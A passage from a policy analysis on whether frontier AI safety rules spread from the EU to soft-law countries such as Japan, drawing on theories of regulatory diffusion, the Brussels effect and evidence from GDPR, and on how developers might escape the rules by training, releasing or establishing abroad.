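- **Bank capital: copying pays and refusal harms.** A badly capitalised foreign bank can bring down American ones, and a country with weak capital rules gives its own banks a poor reputation. After the United States and Britain agreed on a standard, central bankers from the G-10, a group of leading economies, adopted common guidelines in December 1987. By 1994 all 129 countries in one survey had capital requirements, and 92% of them reported a similar risk-weighted method. Markets did most of the work, and international bodies mainly gave technical help.
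- **Money laundering: copying costs and refusal harms.** Strict American reporting rules made secrecy in Switzerland or Liechtenstein more valuable. American threats to cut off individual foreign banks achieved little. In 1989 rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews national laws and names offenders. Turkey changed its law under this pressure, but convergence was slow and incomplete.
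- **Accounting standards: copying pays and refusal does little harm.** Foreign companies had to use American accounting rules to list their shares in New York, and many did. When Daimler-Benz converted its 1993 accounts, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Washington had little need to press anyone.
- **Information on securities trading: copying costs and refusal does limited harm.** Regulators hesitate to hand over confidential data about their own firms. American agencies settled for bilateral deals, more than ninety by the end of 1997.

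To apply the model to frontier AI, suppose the EU is the dominant regulator and Japan the smaller one. One argument for treating AI like bank capital is that Japan could easily copy the European rules. Developers already run tests for Europe, so a Japanese duty to run the same tests would add little work. It would also give Japanese officials a legal claim to the results, which the EU's confidentiality rules otherwise make hard to get. The duty could help Japanese companies that build products on these models reassure foreign customers. And a dangerous model on sale in Japan could harm Europeans, much as a weak foreign bank could harm American banks. If this is right, Japan will move towards the European rules without much pressure from Brussels.

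The argument that AI regulation resembles money laundering regulation starts from free-riding. If models tested under European rules reach Japan anyway, copying those rules adds little safety and may put off developers. Light rules might become more valuable as Europe's become stricter. If European duties led a developer to hold a model back from Europe, countries that allowed it would have it to themselves for a while. Europe would still be exposed to anyone who misused the model from abroad. A deal with Japan alone wouldn't solve this, since the attacker could open an account in Singapore. Simmons expects a strict regulator in this position to want a broad international body that can inspect countries and shame them.

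Neither placement seems right for AI as a whole. Rules on user checks look like money laundering rules, because a gap in one country helps attackers everywhere and companies save money by leaving it open. Evaluations look more like accounting, at least if developers release the tested model in every market, because Japan's failure to require tests then does Europe little harm. Incident information resembles the securities case, in which secrecy leads regulators to bilateral agreements. A large accident could lead to broader ones. When the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995, its risky positions turned out to have been split between exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, and no single regulator had seen the total. The following year, 49 exchanges and clearing houses signed agreements to share information.

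Simmons concedes that the harm from a foreign refusal is hard to measure in advance, and for AI the choice between her categories depends on the size of that harm. Her assumption that the regulator is dominant is also doubtful here. The United States had the largest financial market and many of the biggest firms, while the EU has a large market but few frontier developers. Unlike the dominant regulator she describes, the EU has already delayed other duties under the AI Act.

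### Agreement among large markets

The political scientist Daniel Drezner gives small countries even less influence. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007) that summarises his book *All Politics Is Global*, he argues that governments of large markets set the rules others follow. He considers agreement among the great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global governance. He measures power by the size and diversity of a country's internal market. A review in Ethics & International Affairs (2007) notes that only the United States and the EU, which together took 41% of the world's imports, qualified as great powers by this test.

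On this view, the outcome depends on the EU and the US, and Japan's Act neither dilutes nor protects the European rules. The EU binds frontier developers while the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, and Drezner expects domestic systems this different to produce rival standards or agreements with little content. If Washington adopted binding duties close to Europe's, he would expect Japan to follow, even if its ministries strongly preferred guidance.

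In another Cato Unbound essay (2007), he gives global warming and pandemic prevention as examples of public goods on which the great powers have not agreed. AI safety now resembles these cases.

Drezner's theory fits the influence of the American market but is less convincing about who counts as a great power. China is home to several leading developers, and an agreement without it would leave their models outside the common rules. In Cato Unbound's *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (2007), Drezner accepted that Asia's rise would enlarge the group of great powers and make agreement harder. The United States is also divided. California already binds frontier developers, and New York and Illinois are about to, so the EU has partners there even though the federal government disagrees with it.

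### Soft law as partner, rival and template

Drezner's theory concerns which rules prevail, while Shaffer and Pollack examine what happens to hard and soft law when both address the same issue. Governments may treat the two as alternatives and choose whichever suits a problem. They may also use them as complements, as when agreements on the ozone layer and on bribery began as soft law and became binding once European governments were convinced. Or they may use them as antagonists, adopting one to undermine the other.

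The dispute over trade in films is an example of antagonism between hard and soft law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules gave the United States a framework for opening foreign markets to its films and television. The EU and its allies responded in other forums, with a European declaration on cultural diversity in 2000 and a UNESCO declaration in 2001. A UNESCO convention followed in 2005, which only the United States and Israel opposed. The convention is formally binding, but Shaffer and Pollack regard it as soft law in practice because it contains no real obligations and no binding way to settle disputes. It serves mainly as a counterweight to trade rules when they conflict with cultural policy.

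Some scholars expect binding and non-binding rules to undermine each other when states disagree sharply over who gains from a rule and can contest it in several overlapping institutions. States then fight over voluntary rules much as they would over binding ones, and binding rules become less clear. In the dispute over genetically modified food, the United States and the EU fought over standards in the Codex Alimentarius, a body that writes voluntary food standards, because those standards could count in WTO cases. Meanwhile, WTO judges avoided a direct clash with a newer treaty on biosafety, which made the binding trade rules less clear.

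This predicts cooperation between Japan and the EU, since neither hosts a developer that the other's rules would hurt much, and antagonism between the EU and the United States. A signatory of Washington's voluntary Joint Commitment could argue that its outside audits satisfy the EU's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation. If the EU's AI Office accepted weak audits on that basis, the voluntary American commitment would have weakened binding EU rules without any change to their text.

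But Shaffer and Pollack draw mainly on treaties and international tribunals, where judges have reason to accommodate neighbouring agreements. European courts interpreting a European statute are under less pressure to do so. The softening would more likely come from officials at the AI Office or from negotiators in a trade deal.

Newman and Posner's *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation* examines how non-binding rules change the balance of power inside a country. Every jurisdiction has a faction that wants reform and one that doesn't. An international standard gives the reformers a finished text they can present as neutral best practice, so they no longer have to draft their own or admit to copying a foreign power. This strengthens their bargaining position the next time the issue comes up.

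Newman and Posner's main example is the EU's overhaul of financial regulation around 2000. European governments had argued over accounting for years, and in 1995 the European Commission wrote that their disagreements would make revising the EU's own rules slow. In 2002 the EU instead told listed companies to use international accounting standards written by a private body. Newman and Posner compared six areas of reform. The EU moved close to American practice in all three areas that already had an international template, but in only one of the three that didn't. Six cases cannot prove much, but the documents also show reformers using the templates in this way.

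A foreign template could strengthen a faction like the Japanese group that drafted binding rules for frontier models in 2024. That group lost, but its successors can now borrow from the EU's code of practice, a detailed text that developers can already follow. In Europe, a foreign template could instead help opponents of the AI Act, who could cite a respectable set of voluntary principles from London or Washington as proof that binding duties are unnecessary.

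Templates can also favor the practices of whoever has the most expertise. Early international securities standards reflected the practice of the American regulator, which had more expertise and staff than its counterparts. In AI, companies hold much of the expertise, so templates may end up close to what developers already do.

Newman and Posner limit their claim to places where domestic politics is deadlocked and there is demand for solutions. A government content with its rules has little reason to adopt a template.

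### A few companies with powerful home governments

All these theories fit AI less well than banking or cars, partly because AI has so few companies. Competition theory assumes that governments know fairly well which rules affect which investments. But investment in frontier AI consists of a few large decisions by a handful of developers, so there is no broad flow to measure, and a regulator may be unable to tell a real plan to leave from a bluff. One company's threat to withhold a model might influence a government more than years of gradual losses in an ordinary industry.

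The small number of major AI developers also helps strict regulators. The United States needed foreign governments to act against money laundering because it could not supervise every bank in the world. The EU's AI Office can make demands of OpenAI directly, whatever Japan does. This reduces Europe's reason to press Japan, except over conduct that European law doesn't reach, such as how a company screens its Japanese customers.

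Developers' home governments matter more for AI than in most of the earlier research. In Simmons's financial cases, the strict regulator was also the most powerful state. In AI, the EU has the strict rules for models, while the United States has most of the Western developers and can threaten Europe over trade. Pressure from powerful states could therefore weaken the rules.

Governments have less reason to avoid a race to the bottom when the harm from lax rules falls on other countries. A country that relaxes its rules on factory smoke breathes some of the smoke itself, but if an AI model helps someone build a weapon, the victims may live on another continent. A lax government can then gain investment while other countries bear more of the risk. Cross-border harms also give strict governments a stronger motive to act together, so these harms could either speed up the race or end it.

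Simmons and her colleagues could compare many countries over decades, but researchers studying AI have only a few laws over a few years. More than one theory can also be right at the same time, each for different measures. The practical test is to look at the order of events, the reasons officials gave and what companies changed.

| Theory | A soft-law regime such as Japan | A strict regime such as the EU | Evidence against it |
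|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | Hardens or stays soft for domestic reasons | Moves for domestic reasons | Reforms repeatedly follow foreign ones and track their content |
| Coercion | Hardens if a strict power presses it, perhaps with weak enforcement | Softens if the United States presses it | Rules change without any threat or offer |
| Competition | Stays soft to attract developers; its closest rivals follow | Loosens duties tied to location or internal use | Strict regimes hold firm after developers move |
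| California effect | Gets safer models, and may harden as developers stop objecting | Keeps duties tied to sale | Developers build separate, weaker versions for other markets |
| Learning | Hardens after visible harm or visible success abroad | Softens if the rules cost much and prevent little | Governments move before any results exist, or ignore them |
| Emulation | Copies the form of strict laws without the staff | Little change | New laws come with real testing capacity |
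| Simmons's model | Copies evaluation duties if that pays; resists user checks | Never retreats; presses only where foreign laxity harms it | The strict regime softens because others stayed lax |
| Great-power agreement | Follows if Washington and Brussels agree | Faces rival standards until they do | Small countries settle the rules, or rules converge without US–EU agreement |
| Hard and soft law as antagonists (Shaffer and Pollack) | Complements the EU, as little divides them | Its duties blur under American soft law | The EU applies its duties unchanged despite American opposition |
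| Soft law as template (Newman and Posner) | Reformers borrow a ready-made text and win | Critics cite voluntary rules to demand cuts | Domestic contests end the same way with or without a template |

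## When does a firm apply the strictest rules everywhere?

Once a developer has made a model fit for sale in Europe, it can sell the same model in Japan or prepare a second version with fewer safeguards. European law mostly leaves that choice to the company. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who proposed the theory of the Brussels effect, expects companies to settle on one version if five conditions hold. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists them:

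- The EU market is big enough that the company wants to be in it.
- The EU has the capacity to design its rules and impose them.
- The rules are stringent, so a company that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too.
- The target is inelastic, meaning that regulation does not much change demand for the product.
- The company cannot easily divide its product into one line for the EU and another for everyone else.

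### The five conditions and frontier models

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. They argue that companies have reason to stay in a market that is large in absolute terms, and to sell its version elsewhere if it makes up a large share of worldwide sales. Few developers would give up 15% of their sales to avoid a set of tests, but a 15% share is a weaker reason to sell the EU version worldwide. If a measure costs money for every customer, a company with 15% of its sales in the EU pays six to seven times what European law requires when it applies the measure everywhere.

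Frontier AI developers are more likely to apply EU rules everywhere because there are few of them. When a few multinationals dominate a market, they can all adopt the strict standard without losing customers to a rival that didn't. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. This would work less well in AI if Chinese developers, none of which signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, won customers in Asia with less restricted products.

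The EU only partly meets the condition on regulatory capacity. Siegmann and Anderljung looked for a precedent in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. National regulators had issued 990 fines and penalties under it by the end of 2021. But the Irish regulator, which supervises Google and Facebook, became a bottleneck. A civil liberties group reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The EU avoided this problem for general-purpose models by making the Commission responsible for enforcement. However, the Commission's AI Office may be too small to catch careless companies, in which case the EU's rules would have less influence abroad.

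The EU's rules are the strictest on only some points. METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the EU's code covers harmful manipulation and California's SB 53 does not. SB 53, however, requires summaries of risks from models that a company uses only internally. When each law covers something the other leaves out, the strictest standard combines both, as Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). A developer with a single worldwide standard would therefore follow a mixture of EU and California rules, and a country with non-binding rules would be free-riding on both.

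Demand in Europe looks fairly inelastic. People in Paris are unlikely to move their use of AI abroad just because European rules made a chatbot slightly worse. Siegmann and Anderljung worried more about supply, because companies might delay products in the EU. Frontier developers can easily do this with new models. Demand outside Europe also matters. If European safeguards make a model refuse more requests, customers in Osaka may prefer one without them.

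Whether a company can divide its product depends on how early in production it would have to make two versions. If a rule affects the training data or the training itself, the company may have to split early and train two models, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". One estimate put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million, and the computing power used to train leading models had since doubled about every six months. A late fork is much cheaper. For example, to comply with European driver-assistance rules, Tesla reduced what Autopilot could do in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

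Many AI safeguards fall between these cases. A developer can train a model once, then adjust it with a little further training or filter its answers. Siegmann and Anderljung left open to what extent such late changes would be enough to comply. A filter that blocks questions about weapons runs separately from the model, so a developer could switch it off for one country's customers, much as Tesla did with Autopilot. Refusals trained into the model would be much harder to remove for one country. Two companies could therefore meet the same European duty equally well while giving Japanese users very different protection.

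### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a developer earns 100 from a new model, 20 in a strict market and 80 elsewhere. Model-level measures, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, have a one-time cost of 3. Deployment-level measures, such as user checks, cost 2% of revenue wherever the developer applies them. Running two versions costs D.

| What the developer does | Calculation | Net if D is 3 | Net if D is 1 |
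|---|---|---|---|
| One standard everywhere | 100 − 3 − 2 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Two versions | 100 − 3 − 0.4 − D | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Leaves the strict market | 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Holds back the new model there, losing 10% of sales in that market | 100 − 2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Holds back the new model there, losing 30% of sales in that market | 100 − 6 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Between the first two rows, the developer prefers one standard if D is 3 and two versions if D is 1. It is indifferent when D is 1.6, which is what the deployment-level measures would cost in the other markets (2% of 80).

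The cost of 3 for model-level measures doesn't affect this choice, because the developer pays it either way. If the tests cost 10, the developer would still choose one standard with D at 3 and reject it with D at 1. Siegmann and Anderljung make the same point about fixed compliance costs in general: a company that has decided to stay in the EU has already paid them, so they give it no reason to make a different product for other countries.

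A soft-law country therefore gets model-level safety without having to require it, whether the developer applies one standard everywhere or makes two versions. It gets deployment-level safety only if the developer finds two versions too expensive or has another reason to provide it there. The country could change this by requiring user checks itself, because the developer would then save nothing by leaving them out there.

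The calculation assumes that customers in other markets like the safer version as much as a less restricted one. If they don't, the developer loses some sales there to less cautious rivals. With D at 3, selling two versions becomes the better choice once the safer one loses about 1.8% of revenue in those markets. The developer would still know what its tests had found, but customers there would get a less restricted version without the corrections.

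Leaving makes sense only if the strict market is small. If it brought in 2 of the 100, a developer that left would keep 98, more than it would keep with one standard or two versions. Leaving is better than applying one standard everywhere only when the market is worth less than 5, so the risk of a complete exit is low for a market the size of the EU and high for a small country.

Holding back the newest model from the strict market is a more realistic threat. The calculation assumes that this market keeps an older model that already complies, so the developer avoids new costs there. Holding back is the best option in the table if the developer loses 10% of its sales in that market, but applying one standard everywhere is better if it loses 30%. The two are equal at a loss of 25%.

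A developer that keeps a new model out of the strict market has no legal reason to run that market's tests on it. The soft-law country then gets the model before the strict one does, but possibly without the tests it would otherwise have benefited from for free.

In the same units, the maximum EU fine is 3, while complying in the strict market alone costs 3.4. A developer that worried only about a single fine might therefore break the rules. For the imaginary San Francisco company, exclusion from the market is the bigger threat. Real companies must also consider repeated fines and their reputations, and compliance may cost them far less than in this example.

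### Forecasts and doubts

Siegmann and Anderljung based their August 2022 forecast on the Commission's April 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. The draft's heaviest duties applied to "high-risk" uses, such as AI in medical devices, hiring and policing. These uses made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

They expected makers of medical devices to follow the EU's rules everywhere, because those companies mostly sell one product worldwide and any change that forced them to repeat their safety studies would be very expensive. They were less sure about some software that manages workers and some legal technology, but still thought it fairly likely that the rules would spread for those products. They expected little spread in credit scoring or government uses of AI, where suppliers tend to be national. They thought bans were unlikely to spread because a banned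 product has no European version to sell elsewhere. Among the duties on high-risk systems, they thought those covering risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread.

They thought a Brussels effect was likely for some foundation models, the large general models that others adapt for particular uses. It depended on whether the final Act covered these models and whether developers would have to make changes during training. They thought it could also happen without a legal duty, since a firm that wanted to use a language model to sort job applications might insist by contract that its developer meet some of the EU's requirements. But developers could avoid this by refusing such uses, and OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 already ruled out applications that helped decide who got credit, a job or a home.

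Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He agreed that the rules would influence physical products, since a factory saves money by running one production line. But he expected foreign companies, foreign governments and international standards bodies to help shape those rules.

For software, Engler distinguished between platforms and local systems. LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms learn from one connected network of users, so Microsoft, its owner, would find it hard to apply European rules to only part of it. A company that builds a separate hiring model for each client or region could follow European rules in Europe and less expensive ones elsewhere. Engler thought such a company might keep logs everywhere, because logging costs little once it has built the system, but be less careful about data and testing where no regulator could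 look.

Frontier models share features with both. Developers train one model for the whole world, which makes the model similar to LinkedIn, but they reach customers through apps and accounts that they can set up differently in each country. Engler's distinction therefore leads to the same split between model-level and deployment-level measures as the calculation.

The forecasts differed on whether websites would tell everyone, or only Europeans, that they were talking to a chatbot. Engler expected most sites to tell everyone, since adding a notice is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung gave this only a modest chance, because showing the notice only to Europeans is also trivial. When both options are this easy, the outcome depends on other things, such as whether customers elsewhere would resent a double standard.

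Writing in March 2025, after the Act had become law, Almada doubted that it would be as influential as the GDPR. He and a co-author had argued that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so other jurisdictions could adopt stricter rules than the Act in that area. In his view, many countries also lack the expertise to apply provisions like those on general-purpose models. He also expected resistance from companies that lobby against the rules or split their products, and from governments that want their own approach to AI.

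The lack of expertise mainly hinders governments that want to copy the Act. It doesn't stop OpenAI from selling a European-tested model in a country with no AI regulator. Companies might, however, sell different versions of their products in different markets, which more directly challenges the idea that soft-law countries can rely on Europe.

Since 2022 the EU has added binding duties for general-purpose models, which meets one of the conditions Siegmann and Anderljung attached to their forecast. Several of those duties apply early, when a developer tests a model or protects it from theft, which favours a single standard. The EU has postponed other duties under the Act, so it is not yet known how companies will respond to much of what the forecasts covered.

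### What websites did after the GDPR

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* observes that speculation about the AI Act draws especially on the worldwide influence of European privacy law. The best-known story is that Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere in 2018, although the GDPR did not cover their dealings with Americans. Frankenreiter tested whether other companies had done the same.

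He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, 357 of them American and most of the rest German, every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American sites rewrote their policies around the time the GDPR took effect. In the two weeks around that date, they added text amounting to almost a fifth of their policies on average. On their own, these changes would look like a strong Brussels effect.

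He then looked at 67 services that had one policy for Americans and another for Europeans. Text added between April and July 2018 made up, on average, 13.7 percentage points more of the European policies than of the American ones. The new text was often of no use to Americans. Pinterest's policy, for example, listed rights to see, correct or delete personal data, but introduced them with the words "If you're an EEA user", meaning someone in the EU or a few neighbouring countries.

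Frankenreiter and a colleague hand-coded the privacy policies of 150 American websites against nine GDPR requirements, scoring separately what each policy offered Americans and Europeans. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites (34.7%) met most of the requirements for European users, but only 10 (6.7%) did so for Americans. Fifty-eight treated Europeans better. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter called the decisions of Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm".

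Siegmann and Anderljung cite a more encouraging figure from a Princeton student's thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. The two results are compatible, because a site can offer both rights and still fail most of Frankenreiter's nine requirements. This suggests that companies extended the cheaper or more popular parts of the law to Americans and applied the rest only in Europe.

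Frankenreiter also asked why some sites gave everyone the same rights. If they did so to avoid the cost of running two systems, small sites should have been the most likely to do it, since that cost is largely fixed and a small site has less to gain from paying it. But among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, larger sites were more likely to give everyone the same rights. Sites with more European visitors were also more likely to do so, which does fit the cost explanation. He thinks companies may have been seeking good publicity or a reputation for protecting privacy.

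Privacy policies are a limited measure because they show what companies promise, while much of what happens to the data is hidden. They can also miss unannounced changes. According to Frankenreiter, perhaps the strongest evidence for a cost-driven effect comes from researchers who studied how more than 110,000 websites were built, following them for 18 months. They found that sites cut their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR, even when their audiences were outside the EU. Another team found that many sites still handled cookies, the small files that track people online, differently for European visitors.

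These results fit the idea of early forking. The outside services built into a page are part of its structure, so a company that removes one for Europe may as well remove it for everyone. Companies can easily handle cookies and deletion rights visitor by visitor, and many did. This supports the expectation that AI companies will apply changes to the model everywhere but often won't extend user-level protections beyond the places that require them.

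Facebook, the standard example of a company that applied the strictest rules everywhere, still treated users differently by region. It turned on facial recognition automatically for many Americans but required Europeans to opt in. Before the GDPR took effect, it also moved its contracts with users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Some commentators thought its main aim was to keep those users from relying on European enforcement. People in a country with non-binding rules can thus have much the same written policy as Europeans but no regulator able to make the company follow it.

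Companies can also withdraw rights they granted voluntarily. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let users ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". A soft-law country is less secure when companies apply strict rules there to look good than when they do so because making two versions is costly.

### Do developers apply the EU code's measures everywhere?

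Nobody has yet done a study like Frankenreiter's on frontier AI. The best evidence is in the developers' own documents, and some of it suggests they use a single standard for several regimes.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 both as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU's code. The document covers the same four dangers as the EU code, including harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not list manipulation, so OpenAI could have written a narrower document for California.

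In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic later added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework, which it says serves SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". METR's comparison finds manipulation in the EU's code but not in SB 53, so the addition probably came from the EU's code. Anthropic describes the framework as covering its frontier models, without limiting it to models sold in the EU.

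This shows that a European topic entered a document that covers Anthropic's models generally, but not that Anthropic ran tests it would otherwise have skipped, since it may already have been studying manipulation. To tell whether the change made Japanese users safer, one would need to know which tests the company ran before and after it and what it did about the results.

Other evidence suggests that the code's drafters borrowed a good deal from the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study hosted by the University of Oxford's AI governance group, compared a draft of the safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found passages in the documents that matched measures in the draft. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* also says that the company had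 for years tested its models extensively before release.

The dates support this too. *Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) dates OpenAI's safety framework to April 2025 and Anthropic's to May 2025, before the EU published the final code that July. Meta also has a framework, although it refused to sign the code. Where companies were already doing what the EU now requires, Japan's benefit came from their own decisions or from pressure unrelated to the AI Act. European law may still stop companies from dropping those practices, which would be valuable, but the effect can't be seen as long as they would have continued anyway.

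Both companies still keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal ones. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic says much the same about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each can therefore weaken its voluntary policy without breaking EU or California rules, as long as its legal one remains adequate.

A broader survey provides little evidence of how companies behave. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosures from almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, and more of these were American than from any other non-EU country. But a company may cite the Act because it sells in Europe and apply it nowhere else.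 The article also warns that influence is not the same as impact.

The clearest case of a firm applying strict rules worldwide is, surprisingly, a deployment-level measure. EU rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Anthropic signed the code of practice for these rules and began marking Claude's text and images for users worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). Based on a simple cost calculation, we would expect a company to mark content only for Europeans if maintaining two versions costs little.

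One explanation is that the marks cost almost nothing per user, so leaving them out elsewhere would save very little. Another is that the Act, as Almada notes, can apply to companies outside the EU when people use the output of their systems inside it. A user in Osaka may ask Claude for an article and publish it in Paris. Anthropic has no good way of knowing this in advance, but it doesn't need to know if it marks everything. Anthropic may also have wanted a reputation for openness, as Frankenreiter suspects of the larger websites.

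A developer can check European users more strictly than Japanese ones, and it has a reason to, because each check takes staff time. Siegmann and Anderljung give a comparable example from social media, where Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021 and would need more as its users increased. Of the measures Europe might require, those that need people to look at individual users are the most likely to apply only there.

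## Can developers escape strict rules by choosing where to train, release or establish?

A developer that sells in Europe can apply some safeguards only to its European customers. It can also try to stay outside the European rules, a practice called forum shopping. It might train the model or base the company abroad, release the model elsewhere first, write a licence that excludes users in countries with strict rules, or keep the model for its own staff.

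The table applies each option to the imaginary San Francisco company, which trained its model in Texas and has small offices in Paris and Tokyo. It has no column for Japan because Japanese officials can ask the company questions and give it advice whichever option it picks, and the current Act doesn't let them punish it for any of these choices.

| What the company does | Does it escape the EU's AI Act? | Does it escape California's SB 53? |
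|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad | No, if it sells the model in the EU. Only the copyright duty is in dispute. | No. The threshold is computing power, wherever the computers are. |
| Bases itself abroad | No, and it must appoint a representative in the EU. | No. The law has no exemption for firms based elsewhere. |
| Releases elsewhere first | For a while, as most duties wait for the European launch. | No. The duty to publish a safety framework does not wait for a Californian launch. |
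| Excludes users by licence | Probably, if the licence rules out all use and distribution in the EU. | The law has no exemption for this. |
| Keeps the model for its own staff | Unsettled. | No. Large developers must manage the risks of internal use. |

### Comply, evade or leave

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat a company's choice of where to train, release or establish itself as a move in a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company complies or evades. If companies evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its reach, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company can also leave the market, as Google did in China rather than follow the censorship laws.

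Whether a company complies depends on whether it expects the government to pursue it abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule is worth 5 to a government and costs a company 3 to follow. A company that evades the rule and gets caught pays the 3 anyway, plus a fine of 2. If pursuing the company abroad costs the government 2, it will do so, because the rule is worth more than that. The company can foresee this, so it complies from the start and the government never has to spend the 2. If pursuit instead costs 6, perhaps because the company's home government threatens tariffs, the government won't pursue the company, which can then evade the rule without paying anything. For the EU, the cost of pursuing an American developer depends partly on how the US government would respond.

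Governments that tolerate evasion leave their citizens less protected, but cracking down on it everywhere may push companies to build a separate product for each country or stay out of some markets. Lancieri and colleagues expected governments to insist on their own rules for matters such as training data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They thought a Brussels effect for AI was unlikely in the short to medium term. OpenAI has since written one safety framework for both California and the EU, which goes against that forecast, at least for measures that apply to the model itself.

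Japan's Act contains almost no rules that companies would want to evade, so Japan matters to this question mainly as a place they might use to evade other countries' rules.

### Training or settling abroad

Article 2 of the AI Act applies the rules for general-purpose models to developers that place them on the European market, so a developer that moved its training from Texas to Osaka would have the same safety duties.

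The answer is less clear for copyright. EU law lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works that developers rely on for training data. The AI Act requires each provider to have a copyright policy that covers these opt-outs. Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, this duty applies wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by training under lower copyright standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* compares this to product safety law, under which a toy sold in France has to meet European standards even if it was made in Vietnam.

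The comparison is weaker because copyright is territorial. European copyright law generally doesn't govern copying in Texas, so a policy of complying with it might require nothing there. The recital is meant to close this gap, but under EU case law recitals can only help interpret a rule, not override it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, warned of the clash in a June 2025 policy brief, according to MLex's *EU's copyright, AI rules create extraterritorial gap, think tank report warns* (2025).

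The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice stayed out of the dispute. Their earlier drafts hinted at duties for training abroad, but they later removed the references to recital 106, in which lawmakers had extended the EU's reach, as MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reported. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais called the removal prudent, given the legal uncertainty. The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of the surrounding questions, such as what counts as a valid opt-out.

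*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a taxonomy of ways to get around the EU AI Act, describes how a firm could copy works outside the EU, rely on the ambiguity over whether EU copyright rules apply there, and still sell the finished model to Europeans. Japan would be an obvious place to do this, because a 2018 amendment to its Copyright Act lets firms copy works for data analysis in most cases. This would hurt authors whose books were used in training. But the model would go through the same tests for weapons-related capabilities as one trained in the EU, so avoiding copyright rules this way has little effect on frontier safety.

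Basing the company abroad helps a developer even less. Such a company must appoint an EU representative, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions, according to a summary of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the company breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to appoint a representative unless the model poses systemic risk, so a frontier developer can't avoid the requirement by making its model open source.

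Companies have also sought out friendly regulators inside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues think technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator. Companies can't take this route for general-purpose models, because the Commission oversees them.

EU rules do not reach a company with no European sales or staff. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of how governments could regulate AI models while they are running, finds that the EU's and California's rules bind foreign providers only if they sell into the territory or operate within it. It also notes that no domestic regulator can reach a state that runs a model on its own computers abroad. But a company that wants European customers keeps nearly all its safety duties even if it moves its headquarters or training runs.

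### Releasing late, or never

Delaying a European release works better as an escape, because most of the EU's duties start when a model reaches the European market. A company can launch in the United States and Japan in March and in Europe in September. But it avoids less than six months of duties this way. Pistillo points out that Article 55 and the code of practice require providers to assess systemic risks over a model's whole life, including its development. A company planning a September launch would therefore have to assess, under EU rules, a model that Americans and Japanese had been using since March. A developer can avoid this work permanently only by never launching in Europe.

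Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In June 2024, Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It released them there the following spring.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so neither company was escaping rules already in force for those models. Privacy law and fear of coming rules may have contributed. The delays are therefore poor evidence about the Act's safety duties. They do show that companies will hold a product back from 450 million people over a legal dispute, and that the delay can be temporary.

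### Licences with a map

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Such a developer can't refuse European customers one by one, but it can write a licence that excludes them.

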